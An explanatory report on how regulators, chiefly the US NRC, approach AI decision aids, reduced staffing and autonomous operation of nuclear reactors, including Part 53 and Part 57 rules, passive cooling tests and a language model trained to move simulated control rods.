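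Measured times contain more information than a pass or fail. If crews have thirty minutes to isolate the leak, ten finishes within twelve minutes are more reassuring than ten at twenty-nine, although both count as ten successes. The NRC has applicants allow a margin of error because real performance may vary more than performance in the test. It also has them document the statistical and logical grounds for their conclusion. Its criteria don't specify how many crews to test. In practice, the argument for a design also rests on task analysis, earlier tests and operating experience, but these can't replace the statistical evidence that testing the other 289 crews would provide.

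After installation, the company can keep collecting evidence by recording each diagnosis the aid gives and what the crew finds. The NRC wants such monitoring to show that the validation's conclusions remain true. If the company retrains the model, it has to work out how much of the old evidence still applies, because the new version may fail on different faults.

### What regulators want from AI aids

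The most direct statement on this subject comes from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). One of its examples is a control-room AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. The regulators say no specific standard covers such a system. They would expect the company to identify which existing rules on control rooms and software apply, find the gaps, and deal with the remaining risk. They also want the technology to be as simple as the job allows, which would favour the spare radiation monitor.

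The regulators sort AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be. If a failure could significantly affect safety but people can verify the output before acting on it, the company needs a robust way to do so. If people can't verify the output in a reasonable time, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage. The tube-leak aid would move from the first of these categories to the second as a small leak became a rupture.

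The three regulators worry that operators will trust an AI too much or too little. Operators learn to trust their instruments because these are predictable and easy to cross-check, and some operators can memorise the logic circuits behind them, which they can't do with a neural network. The regulators therefore want designers to consider how much operators need to know about the system, how people and the system itself will monitor its performance, and how people will know when to step in. They suggest that a system may need to display its uncertainty and have alarms for questionable performance. Training may have to cover how to recognise the AI's failures.

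A designer could claim that either version of the tube-leak aid shows uncertainty, since one gives a percentage and the other a table. The regulators don't choose between them. They also acknowledge that no method exists for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail, so *q* in the earlier calculation has no reliable source. They state that the document is neither a requirement nor guidance, so a company can't formally comply with it.

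The International Atomic Energy Agency has been similarly general. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'AIEA envisage d'accroître l'efficacité des centrales avec l'IA*, a 2025 report from the agency consistently treats AI as an aid under human control, not as a substitute for expertise. Both versions of the tube-leak aid would fit that description.

American guidance since 2024 mostly concerns digital control rooms and new reactors in general. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) develops guidance for reviewing how partly failed digital systems affect operators, which is relevant to the scenario with the frozen data link. The fourth revision of the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* still refers reviewers to the 2012 version of NUREG-0711 for the review procedure.

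For new reactors, the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* quotes a rule that plant designs must reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles". It also describes how reviewers can adjust the depth of a review to a design's novelty, safety significance and effects on human performance. The NRC's interim staff guidance for this is *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026). An AI diagnosis would presumably count as novel, but a company could reasonably argue that an aid with no control over equipment deserves a lighter review.

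Researchers are still working out which questions to ask. One of the NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) is, according to its title, an assessment of the technical evidence needed for autonomous reactor operation. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, written at Halden, Bye (2026) asks which boundaries AI is supposed to change in a plant and whether the same safety questions apply to all of them. The NRC will soon publish a new AI strategy, but the plans described in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* centre on the agency's own work, such as helping its reviewers find information faster. A company with a tube-leak aid would still have to propose its own standard for how often crews must recover when the aid is wrong, and persuade the NRC's reviewers to accept it.

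## Could a reactor run without licensed operators in control?

The tube-leak aid is meant for a control room where someone has to decide what to do. Several companies are designing small reactors that should stay safe whatever that person decides, and some hope their reactors will need no one on site to make decisions.

People often conflate three claims about running a reactor without licensed operators: that safety requires no operator action, that automation can control the plant in normal operation, and that nobody needs to understand the plant when something unexpected happens. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a reactor that can cool itself for a week may still need someone to work out why it shut down.

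### The cost of a full crew

Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training. The traditional American rules require four licensed people on shift at a site with one running reactor, or about twenty in all. At an illustrative $200,000 each, they cost $4 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the crew adds about 50 cents per megawatt-hour. A 5-megawatt reactor produces only about 39,000 megawatt-hours, so the same crew adds about $100 per megawatt-hour, more than wholesale electricity in the United States usually sells for. If one operator could watch ten such reactors from a central office, staffing would add about $2.50 per megawatt-hour.

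Many of the intended sites are also hard to staff. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) lists remote communities, military bases, ships and disaster relief among the possible uses. Owners of large plants want smaller staffs too. Idaho National Laboratory's *Advanced Instrumentation, Information, and Control Systems Technologies Technical Program Plan* (2012) aimed to replace a large staff doing mostly manual work with a smaller one supported by technology. Its reasons included human error and a possible shortage of technical workers.

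People also make mistakes that a well-designed machine would not, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the injection of cooling water. The NRC's SPAR-H method for estimating human error starts from a failure rate of one diagnosis in a hundred, then adjusts it for stress, time and training. If a designer can remove the need for a diagnosis, that source of failure disappears.

### Cooling that nobody has to start

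Designers remove the need for operator action mainly through passive cooling, which relies on gravity, convection and conduction instead of pumps. It works best in small reactors, because doubling every dimension of a core gives it eight times the volume to produce heat but only four times the surface to lose it through.

A few hours after shutdown, a large reactor of 3,000 megawatts thermal still produces about 30 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. Someone or something has to keep replacing that water. A microreactor of 15 megawatts thermal produces about 150 kilowatts at the same point. If its core contains 40 tonnes of graphite, which takes about 1.5 kilojoules to warm each kilogram by one degree, the temperature rises at

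$$\frac{150}{40{,}000 \times 1.5} = 0.0025\ \text{°C per second}$$

or 9 °C an hour, even if no heat escapes. In practice some heat does escape through the walls, and the fuel produces less of it every hour. With fuel that tolerates several hundred degrees of extra heating, people would have days to respond, and might not need to respond at all.

Engineers have tested this on real reactors. In April 1986, they disabled the automatic shutdown at the EBR-II reactor in Idaho and switched off the main coolant pumps at full power. The coolant and metal heated up and expanded, which let more neutrons escape, and the chain reaction died down without anyone moving a control rod. In 2023, engineers at Shidao Bay in China cut off the forced cooling of two commercial gas-cooled reactors, each producing about 200 megawatts of heat, and both cooled naturally.

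These tests are strong evidence that some reactors can survive particular failures without an operator. But passive cooling can still fail because of a valve, so somebody needs to know whether the valve is open. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had condensers that could cool the reactor by natural circulation, without a pump. Operators had closed a valve to stop the reactor from cooling faster than the procedure allowed, and then the tsunami in March 2011 cut the power to the valves and indicators. For hours, managers outside the control room believed the condensers were working when they were providing little or no cooling.

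### What the rules now allow

The NRC accepted smaller crews before it rewrote its staffing rules. NuScale, an American company, designed small reactors whose water circulates without pumps, with up to twelve sharing one control room. The standard table of crew sizes doesn't cover so many reactors in one room. NuScale first planned for six licensed operators. In 2021 the NRC approved a plan for three, with no separate shift technical advisor, after the company tested crews on a simulator.

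Twelve of the 50-megawatt reactors in NuScale's certified design produce 600 megawatts, so a crew of three amounts to five operators on shift per 1,000 megawatts. The minimum for a single 1,000-megawatt reactor is four. NuScale's plant doesn't need a separate crew for each reactor, but it still needs operators.

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations goes further. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes it as a voluntary alternative to the older licensing rules and dates the NRC's approval to 25 March 2026. It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The staffing provisions divide plants into two classes, which the eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines (the eCFR is the government's online edition of the regulations):

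| | Interaction-dependent-mitigation facility | Self-reliant-mitigation facility |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safety case rely on human action? | It may | No |
| Who may handle the controls | Operators and senior operators with individual licences | Generally licensed reactor operators |
| Size of the crew | The company proposes a number and supports it with human factors analysis | Enough to monitor the fuelled reactors continually, with somebody responsible at all times |
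| Can the operator shut the reactor down immediately? | Yes | Yes |
| Engineering help for situations outside procedures and training | Required | Required |

eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria for a self-reliant plant. The company must show that the plant meets its safety limits without human action, and that its risk analysis supports this. The division of work must not give people any function that safety requires. The plant must depend only on features that credible human errors can't disable and that need no manual operation when equipment fails. Finally, the analysis must find no important human action that the plant needs as an extra layer of defence. A condenser that an operator can turn off by closing one valve, as at Fukushima, would presumably not qualify.

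At these plants, generally licensed operators replace individually licensed ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The company trains and examines them under an NRC-approved programme and reports their names once a year. Their job is still demanding. According to *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, CustomsMobile's reprint of another section, they have to understand the plant's data, evaluate emergencies, decide whether damaged equipment can still do its work, send out maintenance crews, and notify the authorities.

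While preparing Part 53, the NRC considered how to evaluate plants without any licensed operators. The final rule doesn't go that far. It accepts that a plant can be safe without operator action, but still requires people who understand the plant. Under eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, every plant must also make engineering expertise available to the people on shift, in all conditions, for situations that their procedures and training don't cover. The expert must know the plant and have either a degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science, or a professional engineer's licence.

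eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* gives automation a larger role in normal operation. It permits load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, provided that an automatic protection system, an automated controller or a licensed person can refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. This use of automation was not very speculative, because French reactors have adjusted their power to the grid's needs for decades, with much of the adjustment automated.

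A further proposal, Part 57, covers microreactors and other low-risk designs. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a reactor would qualify only if an accident would produce a dose below 1 rem at the site boundary, somewhat less than an average American receives in two years from natural and medical sources. It could hold no more than 10 tonnes of fuel metals, perhaps a tenth of what a large reactor contains. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would permit remote and autonomous operation, and sites within population centres. Power Magazine quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, describing the designs as "inherently safe, but not inherently ignored", though it also reports that a single licensed operator might oversee several reactors.

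Part 57 is one of the rules the NRC is writing under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order sets a deadline of 23 November 2026 for final rules. Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in October 2026, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called a different rule the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order. That rule amends Part 53 so that companies can use evidence from government demonstration reactors. The 553-page proposal that Patel reported on would amend Part 53 again, and Nieh expected the commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. In March, NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* also listed a planned proposal affecting Part 55, which contains the rules for traditional operator licences. The staffing provisions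 of Part 53 are in force but could soon change.

### A language model that moves the control rods

None of these rules requires AI. A passive reactor with an ordinary controller could satisfy them, and Part 53 defines automation as a device or system that accomplishes a function or task, which covers both simple controllers and AI models. Some researchers still want AI to control the reactor, partly because engineers have to tune ordinary controllers separately for every design.

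In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with 360 million parameters to move control rods in a simulated reactor. Given a desired change in power, the model outputs the rod movement as numbers. A physics simulator called KOMODO carries out the movement, and the model succeeds if the power ends up close enough to the target.

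The model was judged by the resulting power because several different rod movements can produce the same change. It could copy the example in its training data nearly perfectly and still miss the target, or reach the target with a different movement. In the first phase of training, the model learned what valid commands look like, and in the second it learned how to connect them to changes in power.

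With 1,000 simulated examples, the model came within 1 per cent of the target in 6 per cent of its trials. With 100,000, it did so in 92 per cent, and none of its final power levels was off by more than 10 per cent. After the researchers adapted the model to a second, simpler simulator, it succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time.

This is a large improvement, but 92 per cent is far below what a reactor needs. A plant that made one such change every hour would miss the 1 per cent band about twice a day. There were 2,000 trials for each amount of training data. Even if 2,000 independent trials produced no large errors, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 670 (the 95 per cent upper bound), or 13 large errors a year at one change an hour. The figures also cover only the power at the end of the change, and an operator would want to know how high it rose during the change.

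The trained model also moved only the second of two groups of rods in 76 per cent of trials, compared with about 30 per cent of its training examples. It moved both groups in fewer than 4 per cent of trials. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model finding the more reliable strategy, which it may well be for a single change in power. Over months, though, relying on one group could make the fuel burn unevenly, which a one-step test can't reveal.

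Lee and colleagues propose the model as one component alongside other safeguards, and acknowledge that they haven't addressed abnormal operation, faulty sensors or the model's uncertainty. Operators matter most in those conditions. For now, the work bears only on whether automation can control normal operation, where it has to compete with existing controllers.

Automation has controlled research reactors. In the 1980s, John Bernard and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested computer control on the university's 5-megawatt reactor. Their software allowed a rod movement only if reversing the rod could still stop the rise in power in time. A similar check could screen a language model's commands to the rods, because it depends on the reactor's physics and not on how the model chose the command. The check would need accurate readings, however, so a faulty sensor could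 cause errors in both the model's command and the check.

### Surprises when the physics limits the harm

Cognitive systems engineers usually answer proposals for unattended plants by arguing that designers can't foresee everything, so people have to adapt when something happens that the plant wasn't designed for. In their view, automation moves that work to other people, such as maintenance crews, programmers and monitoring centre staff, and can make it harder.

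This reply is weaker for a microreactor than for a large plant, because Part 57 would let a company analyse a "maximum hypothetical accident". The analyst assumes a release at least as bad as any real accident could cause, instead of listing everything that might go wrong, and calculates the dose at the site boundary. If the dose is acceptable, the public is safe from unforeseen accidents as well as foreseen ones, and nobody has to improvise to protect the neighbours.

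The answer is only as reliable as the assumed release. Companies could also choose to analyse the "maximum credible accident", which excludes assumptions they consider physically unrealistic. That may be sensible, but it also depends on somebody's judgement of what can happen. Suppose a contractor painting the building covers the air inlet of the passive cooling system with a tarpaulin. The reactor can tolerate this if the designer thought of it; otherwise, somebody has to notice the tarpaulin or understand why the temperature is rising. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, which is sympathetic to lighter rules for low-risk reactors, warns that the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation will help determine whether the proposal works.

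A limit at the site boundary also doesn't protect the people inside it. SL-1 was a small army reactor in Idaho, the prototype for plants at remote Arctic bases. In January 1961, three men died there when one of them pulled the central control rod too far out by hand during maintenance. Defenders of autonomy can fairly point out that a person caused this accident, but the maintenance would still need people if the reactor ran itself.

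Passive safety gives people more time, which Hollnagel's model treats as the main condition for planning well. If a reactor can stay safe for three days without human action, an engineer who designed it can study the data from another city. The reply from cognitive systems engineering is then still a reason to have people who understand the plant, but no longer a reason to require that they be licensed operators in a control room.

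Building many identical reactors creates a different kind of surprise, because one fault can affect them all. Suppose each of twenty reactors needs an hour of an operator's attention a month, at random times. When one needs attention, the chance that another does too is under 3 per cent, so one person can easily cover all twenty. But if a faulty software update reaches every reactor overnight, all twenty need attention at once. A staffing plan based on the average workload would leave that operator overwhelmed, roughly as the crew at Three Mile Island was, though with much less at stake.

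### Staying competent without practice

Bainbridge's irony, that automation leaves people the hardest tasks and takes away their practice, seems to apply most strongly to an operator who is never supposed to intervene. It is less clear that it applies when one operator watches many reactors. Suppose each reactor has a fault that requires human judgement once every five years, and each operator is on duty a fifth of the time. An operator at a single reactor meets such a fault about once in 25 years, while an operator watching twenty reactors meets one about every 15 months. A central office could therefore give operators more experience than working at a single, very reliable reactor, as long as the reactors are similar enough for the experience to carry over.

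The skills also decay at different rates. In 2014, Stephen Casner and his colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand quite well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, but the result is a concern for remote reactors, where the operator would hardly ever need manual skill and would mainly need to know what is going on.

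The proposed Part 57 would require individually licensed operators to perform their duties often enough to stay proficient. Companies could design their own programmes for this, subject to approval, and could train people on partial simulators or the plant itself instead of a full-scope simulator. The NRC would drop the medical requirement for generally licensed operators because it doesn't expect them to have a role in safety functions. This makes sense if the assumption is right, but if it proves wrong in an accident, the operator who has to step in may be the least prepared in the industry.

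In the proposal, the NRC also notes that members of a very small, close crew at an isolated site may be reluctant to speak up about unsafe practices. It suggests that people outside the crew could help observe by video to spot anyone unfit for work. A remote engineer could similarly check the crew's diagnosis, since mistaken crews are often corrected by someone with a fresh view.

### Who has the last word?

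Today's reactors don't follow the principle that a human must always have final authority. An operator can trip the reactor by hand but can't cancel an automatic trip, so neither the operator nor the automation can keep the reactor running once the other has tripped it. Part 53 keeps this arrangement, since operators in both classes of plant must be able to shut the reactor down immediately.

This rule works well where stopping is the safe choice. Both sides can accept it, because it lets the machine act faster than a person could and still lets operators act on things the sensors don't measure, such as a phone call about smoke. The rule is less helpful when both choices can do harm. If a microreactor is the only source of heat for an Arctic town in January, an unnecessary shutdown could endanger more people than the fault that triggered it. The decision about injection at Three Mile Island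 also carried risks either way.

For such cases, Part 53 still relies on a person. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if protecting the public immediately requires it and no action within the conditions would do as well. A senior operator or a generally licensed operator must approve the departure first. Although this may leave the hardest decision to the person with the least practice, software that could set aside its own safety limits whenever it calculated that this was best would be very hard to test, and a wrong calculation would remove the protection against its other mistakes.

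Under the international conventions on nuclear liability, the company that operates a plant has to pay for nuclear damage whether or not anyone was at fault, so victims wouldn't have to prove whether a person or the automation made the decision. Blame is harder to assign fairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, and Three Mile Island is one of her examples. An operator who watches twenty reactors and nominally answers for all of them could easily end up in that position. To avoid this, a company could write down in advance which decisions the automation makes, answer for those itself, and hold the operator responsible only for decisions the operator had the time and information to make.

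Restarting would be a good place to draw that line. Automation only has to detect that a reading has crossed a limit to shut a reactor down, but somebody has to know why that happened and whether it will happen again before the reactor can be restarted safely. A company at a remote site will want automatic restarts, because flying in an engineer after every false alarm is expensive. It could reasonably allow them for a short list of causes that the automation can confirm, such as a brief loss of the grid connection. After any other shutdown, an automatic restart would mean running the reactor when nobody knows why it stopped.
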